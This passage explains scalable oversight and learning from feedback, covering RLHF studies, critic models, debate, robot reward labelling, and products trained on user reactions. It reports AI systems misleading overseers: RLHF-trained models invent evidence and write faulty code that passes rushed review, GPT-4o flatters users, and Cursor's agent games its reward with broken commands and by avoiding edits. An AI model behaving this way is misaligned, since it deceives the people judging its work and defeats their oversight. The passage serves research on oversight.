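In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a model after it has been trained to win approval. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that produced InstructGPT. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

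For the questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated human judges. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

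The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
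|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

After training, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, the readers did worse than chance.

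The outputs had become more convincing, though the judges put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The question-answering model invented evidence that people found more persuasive than before, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

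People working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the task was within human ability. The failure came from the weaknesses of quick judgments and from training in which the models learned to exploit them. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were correct, the models misled people far less often. The study did not vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so the accounting company cannot use it to work out how many minutes a review needs. But it suggests that an agent trained on six-minute reviews could learn to write faulty patches that look right to a reviewer who has only six minutes.

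### When only an expert with days to spare can tell

Leike and colleagues' other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. They argued that judging research is often much easier than doing it, and that peer reviewers do it routinely. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had the best-placed reviewers they could find judge papers by such an agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

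The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked data. One tested a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked and concluded that no such method existed. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

The reviewers could see these faults because they had spent months on the same questions. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues say this kind of grading takes days, which is why they studied only two papers. That fits the premise that judging is easier than doing, but it is far too slow for training. If each review takes two working days, one expert would need eight years to judge 1,000 papers. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions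 in their own way.

Ordinary peer review is faster but much less reliable. NeurIPS, the conference the original papers were written for, has twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The agents also collected reviews from AI models as they worked. An AI reviewer built into the system read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the experts later raised, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints and usually recommended a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

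### How much an assistant helps

Experiments on assisted judgment need tasks that the judges cannot do alone but whose answers somebody knows. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did.

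Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022, using the known answers to multiple-choice questions in place of the experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions in specialist subjects. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories. Both results also beat the model alone, which scored at most 66% and 67%. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, to ask about each option separately and to request quotations they could look up in the story.

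The experiment was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions in each condition. Anthropic left out the best participant in each group because these two did better unaided than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them if the work were really too hard for people to judge. They sometimes believed the model when it confidently gave a wrong answer. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

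Later studies have found smaller gains, or gains only under certain conditions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people worked with a highly accurate model. None of the structured methods tested had an overall advantage over simply consulting the model. When a model is usually right, a person has less to add and has to notice the few cases in which it is wrong.

It is hard for people to notice when an AI assistant is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgment is most needed. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

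The kind of help an AI assistant gives also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made the checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's also gave better results than either set of ratings alone. For the accounting company, this suggests that an assistant should give the engineer a working attack that she can run, without including its opinion of the patch.

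### Critics that look for bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a language model built to help people review code. OpenAI's contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, with known bugs to look for. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reward modelling.

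Contractors working without help took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs that had been added to the programs. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also raised trivial complaints and reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and deleted or edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed bugs and false reports would be best for training.

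They also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person rechecked the answer using the critique, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. Part of the difference may arise because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but this selection is also useful when review time is limited.

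The programs were short, whereas the real bugs in a large system may be spread over many files. A contractor can confirm a bug in a short program by running it, but confirming a design flaw in the encryption code might take longer than the company can afford to pay for.

### Letting two models argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as another way to help a judge. Two models argue for opposite answers, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

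Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong.

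| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges who saw a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story, who get at least 89% right. The study collected 6,476 human judgments in more than 1,000 hours, an average of over nine minutes each across all the formats. Anthropic estimates that reading a story of that length takes 15 to 30 minutes, so debate might save half the judge's time or more in this case.

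In the experiments with AI judges, choosing more persuasive arguments made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Training is therefore likely to make a lone adviser more misleading, while stronger arguments on both sides of a debate tend to favour the truth. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not improve accuracy. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater with the right one had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

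The setting made debate easier because the debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, and because the judge could trust the marked quotations. Without them, a debater could have made up a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's answer was assigned at random. But this is a weak baseline, because a real adviser would often be right more than half the time.

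More recent evidence casts doubt on the advantage of truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well people and language models persuade others of true and false claims. True claims had a smaller advantage when a language model was arguing than when a person was. Models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners had little confidence in their answer, and did relatively worse with false claims only when listeners were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opponent to point out errors, so they do not test debate directly, but people need help most on questions where they have little confidence.

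### Judging long work in pieces

When work is too long to judge as a whole, people can judge parts of it. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use hierarchical reinforcement learning to study what an agent can learn if people can evaluate only outputs below a certain size. In the redesign of the accounting program, for example, a high-level policy might choose to rebuild the invoice export and then the login page, and a low-level policy would write the code.

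Yan and Lipton prove that an agent can learn a whole task from judgments of its pieces if people can give each piece a score. They measure regret, which here means the total reward lost over all attempts compared with the best policy. Their algorithm has sublinear regret, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. For example, if regret equalled the square root of the number of attempts, the agent would lose 10 points over 100 attempts and 100 points over 10,000, so its average loss would fall from 0.1 points per attempt to 0.01.

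If people can only compare options, comparing the individual pieces of work is not enough. An engineer can say which of two versions of a program's export feature is better, and which of two login pages, but her answers do not show whether the program needed a new login page. Yan and Lipton show that learning from comparisons requires feedback on both the high-level choices and the low-level work, and they give an algorithm for choosing which comparisons to request.

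The high-level comparisons can be short, since an engineer can compare two plans without reading the code. But the proofs apply to a formal model in which the value of the whole is the sum of the rewards from its parts. Real work doesn't always fit that model, since a novel's chapters can each be good but contradict one another, and two safe pieces of code can be unsafe when combined.

### Mistakes that pass from one agent to the next

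Leike and colleagues name the accumulation of errors as an important open question for recursive reward modelling. If A₁ misses some security holes, people will reward A₂ for code that contains them, and A₂ may then give worse help with A₃. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each level adds new mistakes at a rate a and carries over a proportion r of the mistakes from the level before:

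error at level k = a + r × (error at level k − 1)

Suppose each level adds an error of 5% (a = 5%). If each level also corrects half of the mistakes it inherits (r = 0.5), the total error rate never exceeds 10%, however many levels there are. If every mistake passes on unchanged (r = 1), the rate reaches 25% after five levels. If inherited mistakes grow by a fifth at each level (r = 1.2), the rate reaches 37% after five levels.

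Leike and colleagues suggest keeping r low by using several agents that check one another, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could show that the whole series is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction, in which each step follows safely from the last. Having agents check one another helps less if they make the same mistakes, as the AI judges of computer tasks tended to do. None of the experiments described here measured r, because each had only one level of assistance.

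Leike and colleagues also worry that people may forget to have something judged. The helpers for the novel check plot, grammar, characters and prose, but none of them checks whether the author copied passages from other books. Training could then favour copying, since well-written copied passages would raise the score. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out. People could also judge a division by its results in the real world.

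The second agent would help with omissions it can recognize, but people have to train it to recognize them. Real-world results are harder to fake but may come too late, as with a gene that changes an ecosystem over decades. Even a complete list of aspects may not be enough. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer found many of the decisive faults but gave them too little weight.

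The experiments have tested parts of recursive reward modelling but not the full recursion. The closest is CriticGPT, a model trained by reward modelling to help people judge another model. McAleese and colleagues called it only the first step, and said they did not know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work for it. They also did not train a new code-writing model on the assisted judgments. They wrote that the ideal test would compare a model trained on judgments made with critiques to one trained on judgments made without them, but they considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, while warning that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

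## Does it work on physical robots and in products with real users?

Most of the experiments described so far used games, simulators or test questions, where attempts take few resources and failures harm nobody. Failures of physical robots and commercial products can cause harm, and the two differ greatly in how much human judgment costs. A robot often needs a person beside it for every attempt, while the users of a popular chatbot react to its answers without being paid.

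### Slow attempts and manual resets

Christiano's Atari agents played 930 hours of game time in about a day of computing, but a robot arm cannot run faster than real time. For *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 972 attempts at folding a towel with a two-armed robot, which took 20 hours, or about 74 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would take one robot 86 days of continuous operation.

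That figure leaves out the time someone spends resetting the scene between attempts. In the real-robot experiments in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor rearranged the objects by hand after every attempt. For the single-arm tasks, software also confined the arm to a safe region, because an untrained policy can damage the robot or its surroundings.

With so few attempts available, a robot has to learn as much as possible from each one. Mao's towel task has eight stages, from pulling one towel out of a pile to placing it folded in a box. A pass-or-fail reward would score a failure at the last stage the same as a failure at the first, so reward models for robots usually estimate how much of the task is complete at each moment of a video.

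### Scoring progress from video

A cheap way to estimate progress is to assume that it rises steadily with time, so that the middle frame of a successful video scores 0.5. This fails when the robot drops something or needs five tries at one step. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, a project led from NVIDIA, instead give the reward model a written list of subtasks. The model looks at the camera images, picks the subtask that the robot has yet to finish, and estimates how much of it is done:

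progress = (subtasks finished + fraction of the current one) / number of subtasks

Suppose the robot is assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks. It has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and the wing it attached earlier still counts. The reward for an action is the change in progress, so the reward for dropping the screw is about -0.06.

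The model can also pick the wrong subtask. If it mistakes inserting the screw for the next subtask, tightening it, it is trained to give tightening a progress of zero. The estimate is then 7/9, or 0.78, which is wrong but not far off.

To train such a model, people have to label videos. Scoring progress at many points is slow, so Cao and colleagues asked annotators to mark only where each subtask ended and the stretches where the robot was doing badly or had lost progress. Software turned these marks into a progress curve that rises more slowly during clumsy work and drops when the robot loses its hold on a part. Twelve annotators tried each method on 100 recorded attempts, and two reviewers checked every annotation.

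| What annotators marked | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Quality of the robot's actions | 1.4 | 90% |
| Ends of subtasks | 1.1 | 96% |
| Subtasks and quality | 1.5 | 90% |

Marking both took 42% less time than scoring progress directly. Marking subtasks alone was even faster, but the resulting curve does not show the robot dropping the screw.

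Mao and colleagues simplified the labels differently, by asking annotators to compare two moments in a video and say whether the robot had moved towards the goal, moved away from it or made no real progress. The reward model learned to predict these labels and to recognize a finished task. Software then added up the predicted changes to produce a progress curve. In a test with five annotators, one person labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking subtasks.

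Subtasks were the quickest thing to mark in Cao's test but the slower option in Mao's. The tasks and labelling tools differed, and the end of a towel fold may be harder to pinpoint than the moment a screw is in place. A laboratory with a new task would have to time both methods to learn which is faster.

### What the labels cost

In *RoboAtom*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that marking the individual actions in robot videos costs about $100 per hour of video. At that rate, labelling their 16,882-hour dataset entirely by hand would have cost about $1.7 million. They instead reused some existing labels and had people mark a few attempts at each task. Software then used signals such as the gripper opening to transfer the marks to other attempts that followed the same sequence of actions. With one labelled example per task, the software labelled every action correctly in 69% of videos.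 Their reported improvements in robot control come from simulators.

A reward model already trained on many tasks needs few labels for a new one. Cao's group first trained theirs on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to each long task with 15 labelled attempts. On the airplane and a toy car, it predicted progress more accurately than rival models trained on 100 attempts. Each attempt lasts three to five minutes, so 15 of them make about an hour of video, which would take an hour and a half to label at the speed Cao's group measured. At Wei's price, labelling those 15 attempts would cost $100, and labelling 100,000 would cost about $670,000.

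A general AI judge needs no labels for the new task. Given the same list of subtasks, GPT-6 Astra tracked the toy car's progress much better than Cao's model did before adaptation, but not as well as the adapted model. Scoring one 340-second attempt at one frame per second cost about $38. A person paid $100 per hour of video could mark the actions in the same attempt for about $9. The two jobs are not identical, but a person may still be the cheaper judge here. GPT-6 Astra also took 42 seconds per frame, so scoring the frames one after another would take almost four hours per attempt. Cao's smaller model took 0.16 seconds per frame on a single processor.

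### Whether the robots improved

Mao and colleagues used their reward model to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate. Training gave more weight to actions that moved the towel towards the box, and little or none to actions that set it back. On a physical robot, the resulting policy folded the towel correctly within two minutes in 99.4% of trials. A policy that imitated every recording equally succeeded in 62.1%, and one that used an earlier reward model, SARM, in 78.5%. Combining SARM's weighting method with the new reward model gave 92.3%, so most of the gain over SARM came from the reward model and its labels. These results cover only one task, and Mao's group tested its own method.

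Cao's group used progress in a similar way on the airplane and the toy car. A policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations succeeded 25% of the time. The researchers collected 12 more attempts at each task and compared weighting actions by progress with weighting them equally. They then trained the best policies for a second round on 12 new successful attempts.

| Task and round | All actions alike | Weighted by progress |
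|---|---|---|
| Airplane, first round | 42% | 58% |
| Toy car, first round | 42% | 58% |
| Airplane, second round | 50% | 75% |
| Toy car, second round | 42% | 67% |

Each percentage comes from 12 trials, so the difference in the first round is two successes and could easily be luck. However, all four comparisons favour weighting. In total, it succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, against 21 of 48 for the alternative, which is reasonable but not strong evidence that weighting helps.

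In these experiments, the reward model scored finished recordings and the robot learned mainly by imitation. This saves robot time. It should also limit over-optimization, because a policy that imitates recorded actions has less opportunity to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. However, the policy learns little about situations missing from the recordings.

### People who take over the controls

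To learn beyond its recordings, a robot has to practise, usually under a person's supervision. In one common arrangement, the supervisor takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck, and the robot learns from both its own actions and the corrections. In "Trial without Error", a classifier eventually replaced the person who blocked an Atari agent's dangerous moves. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for robots that are wasting time but are not in danger.

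Their system estimates a value V for the robot's situation, which runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. It then checks whether V has been rising as fast as it should:

risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected gain − actual gain)

Older steps count for less. Ignoring that discount, suppose V is 0.3 and should rise by 0.02 per step. If the robot has made no progress for ten steps, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it made normal progress in nine steps and V fell by 0.05 in the other, the risk is only about 0.05. This matters because a robot often loses a little progress while it adjusts its grip.

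When the risk gets too high, the software takes over. It searches a collection of earlier interventions for a similar problem, finds a good position that the robot reached later in that earlier attempt, and steers the robot towards it. Deng and colleagues tested this with one physical arm on five tasks, including inserting a computer memory module and folding a towel. With HiL-SERL, an established training method, the supervisor controlled the robot for 34.3% of the steps. Adding UniIntervene reduced this to 14.6%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 trials per task, this rise is less well established than the fall in human control.

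This measure counts only the time a person spends at the controls. For ten hours of practice, that time would fall from about 3.4 hours to 1.5, but someone still has to reset the scene and watch for problems the software cannot handle. Collecting the earlier interventions also took human work. The saving in working hours is therefore probably well below 57%, unless one person can supervise several robots at once.

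### How good the corrections are

Training methods often treat a human correction as an example of the right action. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They scored actions using a value function, trained beforehand in the simulator, that estimates how quickly the robot can finish from any position. The human's action scored higher than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where 50% would mean no advantage. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing.

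Part of the explanation may be that people took over at difficult moments, usually after progress had stalled, which supports the rule Deng's system uses. They steered with a hand controller while watching two camera views. The value function may also have underrated some corrections. If a person grasps an object from the right but the trained policy has learned to grasp it from the left, a good plan may get a low score. The result comes entirely from simulation, where researchers can easily train such a reference, and supervisors of physical robots may do better or worse.

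Q-OIL, the method in the paper, treats corrections as hints about where to explore and gives a small bonus to every step under human control. On its own, this bonus would make the mistakes that led the supervisor to step in look valuable, because in reinforcement learning the value of an action includes the rewards that follow it. The robot could then earn more by getting stuck. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without. The robot chooses actions using the first, but the first takes its estimate of later rewards from the second, so the bonus does not spread to earlier mistakes. In simulation, large bonuses ruined training without this separation.

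The method was also tested on physical robots with two arms. In one task, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while a standard method that imitates the corrections never succeeded. In the other, it poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% for the standard method. The supervisor also controlled the robot for fewer of the training steps, 18.1% instead of 25.2% for the bottle and 10.7% instead of 23.8% for the beans. Each method appears to have been trained only once per task, so another run could give quite different figures.

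### Users as judges

In a product, users evaluate the agent's work as a side effect of using it. They click a thumbs-up, accept a suggestion or complain, and the company pays only to record and process this feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer will get a "Love" reaction from a user. Such reactions are rare, but they correlate with whether users keep coming back. Over ten past updates to the chatbot, the predicted rate of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate among real users. This shows that the company could forecast how many Love reactions a new version would get, but not that answers with more of them are better. The paper warns that the reward model mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

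Giving feedback of this kind too much influence can make a model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

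The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A made-up example shows how giving users' ratings more weight can favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.3, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.42. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62.

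OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the causes, and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It did explain why testing missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of those required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

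Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The few testers, who had time to think, had noticed a problem that a much larger amount of free user feedback concealed. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good. It had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

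### Training a coding assistant on its users

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has trained two of its models on what programmers do with their output. The first, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers find bad suggestions distracting, so the model has to know when to suggest nothing. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains that the training favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above a chosen threshold. For example, a reward of 3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for silence makes a suggestion worthwhile only if

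3p − (1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance of acceptance. The threshold is therefore 25%.

Shomil Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so the feedback always comes from a recent version of the model.

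The second model, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands, much like the accounting company's bug fixer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, and then updates, tests and releases the model. In a trial with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures for its own product and gave no margin of error. AI Beat covered the post in March 2026 in *The agent learns to dodge*.

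The company also disclosed two cases of reward hacking:

- The training software discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the agent began issuing broken commands, because an attempt that the software discarded could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, and code that it did not write could not lose points. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

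Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulator, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need working code will object. Cursor's two cases only partly support this, since each was a flaw in how the company turned behaviour into rewards, and its own monitoring caught the second. The argument also depends on users noticing the problem. A programmer soon notices an agent that never edits anything, but users often liked the flattering GPT-4o, and a programmer may keep an edit for years without seeing that it opens a security hole.

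### Expensive feedback and biased feedback

The results on physical robots come from short tabletop tasks in a laboratory, often with only 10 to 30 trials per result. The product results come from real use on a very large scale, but companies selected and reported them, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

An annotator who marks the moment when a robot drops a screw identifies a specific failure, and a second person can check the mark against the video. Developers can pay for more of these judgments, and better instructions or a second opinion can reduce most kinds of mistake in them. Corrections from a person who takes over the robot's controls are noisier and take more of that person's time, but they come when the robot needs help. A thumbs-up from a user gives little information about what was good in an answer. Users also tend to favor answers that please them immediately, and collecting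 millions of ratings doesn't correct that bias.

Free feedback is also available only to companies with many users. Jackson and colleagues found individual reactions so noisy that training needed very large batches, drawn from billions of words and word fragments in each cycle. The accounting company might have 2,000 customers who report a few bugs a day, so it could not train this way even if every customer rated every fix.

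A company learns more from whether an edit stays in the code than from the user's first reaction to it. A customer of the accounting company might give a patch a thumbs-up because the export works, then discover a month later that every apostrophe has vanished from the invoices. The company would catch this mistake if it waited that month before rewarding the patch. But at Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, the feedback would then apply to an agent 144 versions out of date.
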